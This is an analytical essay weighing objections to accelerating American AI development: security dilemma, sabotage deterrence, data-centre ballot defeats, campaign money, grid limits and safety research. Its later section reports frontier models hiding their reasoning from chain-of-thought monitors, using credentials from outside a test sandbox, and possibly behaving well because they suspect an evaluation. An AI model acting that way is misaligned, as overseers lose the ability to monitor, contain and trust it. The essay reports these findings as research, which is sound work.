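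President Trump says the United States is ahead of China and, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him, "frankly, I want to keep it that way". A better version of this argument treats the lead as a means to safety, because moving fast now would leave time for caution later. A country two years ahead could take an extra year for precautions and still finish first, which a two-week lead wouldn't allow.

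Aviation is a good precedent for learning through use. Airliners became far safer over decades of growing air travel because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers and regulators acted on the findings. Slowing AI down also slows this kind of learning. The precedent is strongest for faults that harm a limited number of people at a time, because people must survive a failure to learn from it.

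### Does an American race provoke China?

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma". A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and it may end up in more danger than before, although nobody wanted a conflict. Robert Jervis later worked out that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can help someone repair or exploit them.

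Suppose acceleration brings powerful American AI forward by 12 months and alarms China into speeding up by 6. The American lead grows by 6 months instead of 12, an offset ratio of 0.5. If China sped up by 15 months, the ratio would be 1.25, and the lead that acceleration was meant to extend would shrink by 3 months. In both cases, everyone has a year less to prepare for powerful American AI.

During the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, the United States raced against a threat that wasn't there. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 such missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap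 in 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had several times as many.

The Americans kept building and had more than 1,000 land-based missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American buildup looks perverse if its aim was to face fewer Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union would have built some anyway, and its leaders had other reasons to build more, including their humiliation over Cuba. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary in the late 1970s, complained that the Soviets built whether America built or cut. So the episode is good evidence that the leader in a race can panic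 about a rival who is far behind, but we can't estimate the offset ratio from it.

An error that large about released AI models is unlikely today, since anyone can test them, but models that companies have not released are easier to misjudge.

Supporters of acceleration reply, with some evidence, that China would race anyway. In July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the current American race can't have started the Chinese one. A shortage of chips also limits how much Chinese developers could speed up in the next year or two, however frightened they were. Over five or ten years, though, their government could respond by building more chip factories and power stations. The offset ratio is therefore probably low at first and higher later, but nobody has measured it.

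Statements by Chinese officials are little help. TechRadar reports that in September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "malicious competition" in AI, but he might have done so whether or not that competition changed what China builds. But anyone who says that chip export controls spurred China to catch up accepts that China reacts to American policy, so they need to explain why it would react to the controls but not to the race.

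### Would a race invite sabotage?

Rivals could also respond to a race by attacking the leader. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten other states whether it kept control of the technology or lost it. That state's rivals already have ways to stop it, such as cyberattacks. If every state expects to be stopped, none will make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It says such deterrence may soon exist, but denies calling for attacks.

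A race for dominance can defeat itself if it makes a successful attack likely enough. Suppose racing gains 12 months and a successful attack causes a 24-month delay. Racing then loses time on average if it raises the chance of such an attack by more than 50 percentage points. If the delay would be five years, the threshold falls to 20 points.

Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes suggest the loss may be closer to months than years. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret one, so the sabotage may have backfired. An AI developer could restore damaged software from a copy, though it couldn't quickly replace a ruined data centre. The attacker also has to notice in time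 that a project is close to success, which gives the leader a reason to hide its work. The mechanism behind the sabotage argument is clear, but the probability the argument depends on is a guess.

### Did fast building turn voters against data centres?

Acceleration can also fail at home if people who dislike how fast companies are building AI vote to stop them. Nuclear power is the usual example. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but American utilities ordered no more reactors for almost 30 years.

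But the decline had begun well before the accident. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, and none of the reactors ordered between 1974 and 1978 ever opened. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs had risen steeply. Haste was partly to blame for the costs. In the mid-1960s, utilities had begun ordering reactors three or four times as large as any they had run, and engineers then had to change the designs during construction. Before Three Mile Island, public opposition was a smaller obstacle than money. In 1976, proposals to restrict nuclear power failed in all seven states that voted on them.

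Data centres have done much worse with voters, without any comparable accident. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Residents of Piqua, Ohio, also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta project. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for how quickly data centres were being built, although he had told regulators in September to stop issuing permits.

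The voters' complaints were only partly about speed. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger about electricity bills, pollution and having no say. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organizer in Texas says rural people resented tax breaks for data centres while their schools were closing. A slower build-out would give utilities time to add supply and towns time to hold hearings, but the tax breaks would be just as unpopular. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups objected to pollution and the lack of public oversight at a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The company had boasted of getting it running in 122 days, so at least there, speed and the lack of oversight were closely connected.

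Some of the opposition may come from fear of AI itself, which slower construction wouldn't remove. A September poll cited in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". To separate the effect of this fear from the effect of speed, researchers could compare opposition in towns where developers pushed through equally large projects at different speeds.

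The 40 defeats exaggerate the opposition somewhat, because more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, in places where opponents were already organized. Stanciuc reports a more representative NBC exit poll, in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Was this the AI election?* that when another poll let people name their most important issue freely, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres. The two results are compatible, because many people who wouldn't think of an issue themselves will agree that it matters when a pollster mentions it.

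Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Suppose acceleration had brought all of that planned capacity forward by a year, and the restrictions now delay 45 percent of it by six months. The average delay is 2.7 months, against 12 months gained, so the offset ratio is about 0.23. The restrictions would have to last almost 27 months for acceleration to have backfired. Hinojosa wants a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. The 0.23 estimate assumes that speed caused all of the opposition and that no developer moves its project to another state, so the true ratio is probably lower. Permanent bans would raise it, and some Ohio towns have already written restrictions into their charters.

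### Campaign money and state laws

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the election. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In the closest races, most Republicans that either side supported lost.

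The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". One defeat in a very good year for Democrats can't show that the money lost Graham votes. A high win rate can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that the cryptocurrency industry's main group claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races, but won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

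The campaign against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, is more informative. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in a June primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Attack advertising can make an issue more prominent, but Bores has an interest in saying that it did, and he gave no figure. Public First's larger sum may also have done more to raise the issue than Leading the Future's did. On this evidence, Leading the Future's spending was closer to futile than to perverse.

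The election still makes strict AI laws more likely. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, but that the large Democratic majorities now have less need to compromise on AI. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. If Hashim is right, new restrictions would mostly result from an election decided by other issues, and they would be evidence that acceleration defeats its own aims only to the extent that fast AI development affected the outcome.

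It is clearer that attempts to override state AI laws have not stopped states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order against them, which was expected to affect California most, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within ten days of the order. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

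The order may have provoked some of this. Legislators who expect Congress to override them have a reason to act first, like the landowners who cut their trees before woodpeckers arrived. They may also resent being told what to do. But states had been introducing more AI bills every year before the order, and news reports about children harmed by chatbots would have produced new bills without it. Levy also reports that legislators had given up broad bills that governors considered too hard on the industry and come back with narrower ones. A simple backlash would not produce more proposals while making some of them milder.

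The attempt to override state laws has failed so far, and the evidence that it backfired by prompting more of them is weak. A comparison between states would be better evidence. If the states with the most to lose from the order passed more laws than similar states with less to lose, the order probably caused some of those laws. Even the main federal bill has moved away from overriding the states. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act, released in November, that sets a federal minimum.

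### Power, imports and productivity

Another objection is that pushing for faster AI achieves little because other constraints limit the pace. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency said that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were slowing growth, and that developers wouldn't build everything they had planned. Doubling in about five years is still growth of roughly 15 percent a year, so these constraints slow the build-out but don't stop it.

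These limits matter more for what extra money can achieve. If utilities can connect only ten data centres a year, a subsidy that raises the number of applicants from 20 to 30 doesn't get any more of them connected and just makes them pay more for scarce equipment. There are signs of this already. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that prices had climbed for memory chips and other things data centres need, and that AI's effects on prices had raised overall inflation. Where the grid is the limit, tax breaks for data centres are close to futile, but faster approval of power lines would help.

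The build-out has also added surprisingly little to the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Furman, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimated that the spending had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment did fall, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, though Furman's figures don't show how much of the fall AI caused.

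This is strong evidence against the claim that building data centres is making Americans much richer now. Furman left productivity out of the simulation, so it isn't evidence about what people will eventually do with AI. He sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects so far, though they expect large and lasting ones.

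Such delays are normal. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not raise American factories' productivity much until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the factories around them. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 the internet would seem no more important to the economy than the fax machine. Information technology was already driving a productivity boom when Krugman made that prediction.

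Predictions that AI will soon stop improving have a poor record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

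Todd's findings are consistent with Furman's. Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Models, however, have become much more capable than people expected. So the claim that AI would not get much better was a bad futility objection, but the claim that better AI will take years to raise output is still a reasonable one.

Fast progress also doesn't show that government efforts to accelerate AI worked. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, increased their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Most of that growth would probably have happened whoever was president. Supporters of acceleration who take credit for it have to estimate how much was due to policy, just as supporters of a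 pause have to show that developers would not have slowed down by themselves.

### Damage to mathematics

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. This is a jeopardy objection to one way of pursuing faster AI.

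The history of mathematics offers them some support. In the nineteenth century, people who failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem developed ideas that became a large part of modern number theory. If a machine had delivered a proof, mathematicians might have developed those ideas much later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians complained that the proof didn't explain why the result was true.

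But mathematicians can study a machine's proof as they would anyone else's, and some proofs will contain new ideas, so the size of the harm is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how often mathematicians reuse methods from AI proofs and from human proofs on other problems. A change of design might also remove much of the harm without slowing AI. For example, companies could judge their models partly by how well mathematicians understand the results.

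### Does safety work keep up?

The more serious jeopardy objection is that faster AI development outpaces safety research. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in four years, and making it safe would take six years of work at today's rate. Two thirds of the work will be done in time. If acceleration doubles the speed of AI development, AI becomes dangerous in two years. Two thirds of the safety work would still be done if its speed also doubled, but only half if it went 1.5 times as fast, and a third if it didn't speed up at all. So acceleration leaves the world less prepared unless it speeds up safety work at least as much as it speeds up AI development.

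Some kinds of safety work may pass that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI is much less useful when nobody can score the result. In *TASTE*, published the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people.

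Oversight has deteriorated in at least one respect. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things monitors read. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A November study at OpenAI by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This objection is more specific than "speed outruns safety", because one of the things that make models more capable also makes a safety method less useful. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace that method yet.

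There is also evidence of improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model during testing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This supports the idea that developers learn from their models' faults. But in the institute's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96 percent of the time, so some of the good behaviour may depend on suspecting a test.

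These findings suggest that safety research speeds up where success is easy to measure and falls behind where it isn't. They do not show how much of the necessary work has success that is hard to measure, which largely determines whether acceleration makes AI more dangerous.

### Stock objections to acceleration

The objections about imports, grid connections and moratoria include figures that others can check. The objections about the security dilemma, sabotage and the loss of oversight have clear mechanisms, but there is no agreed estimate of how large the effects are. Some other objections to acceleration have neither a clear mechanism nor a figure to check, and are no better than the claim that regulation will drive AI companies into bankruptcy.

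In October the journalist Sigal Samuel compared the race to "Russian roulette", as Hashim and colleagues report. Her comparison gives no odds for AI and no way to work them out, whereas the odds in Russian roulette are one in six for each pull of the trigger. An opponent of nuclear power or genetic engineering could have used it just as easily. After the November votes, Representative Greg Casar predicted a "much bigger AI earthquake" in American politics within a few years. He may be right, but he didn't say what would count as one.

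Warnings about an AI bubble are often vague, but the economic damage can be estimated. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Anthropic's sale of shares would speed up AI while leaving Americans "holding the bag" if the bubble burst. In Furman's model, if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be an unpleasant slowdown but well short of a recession.
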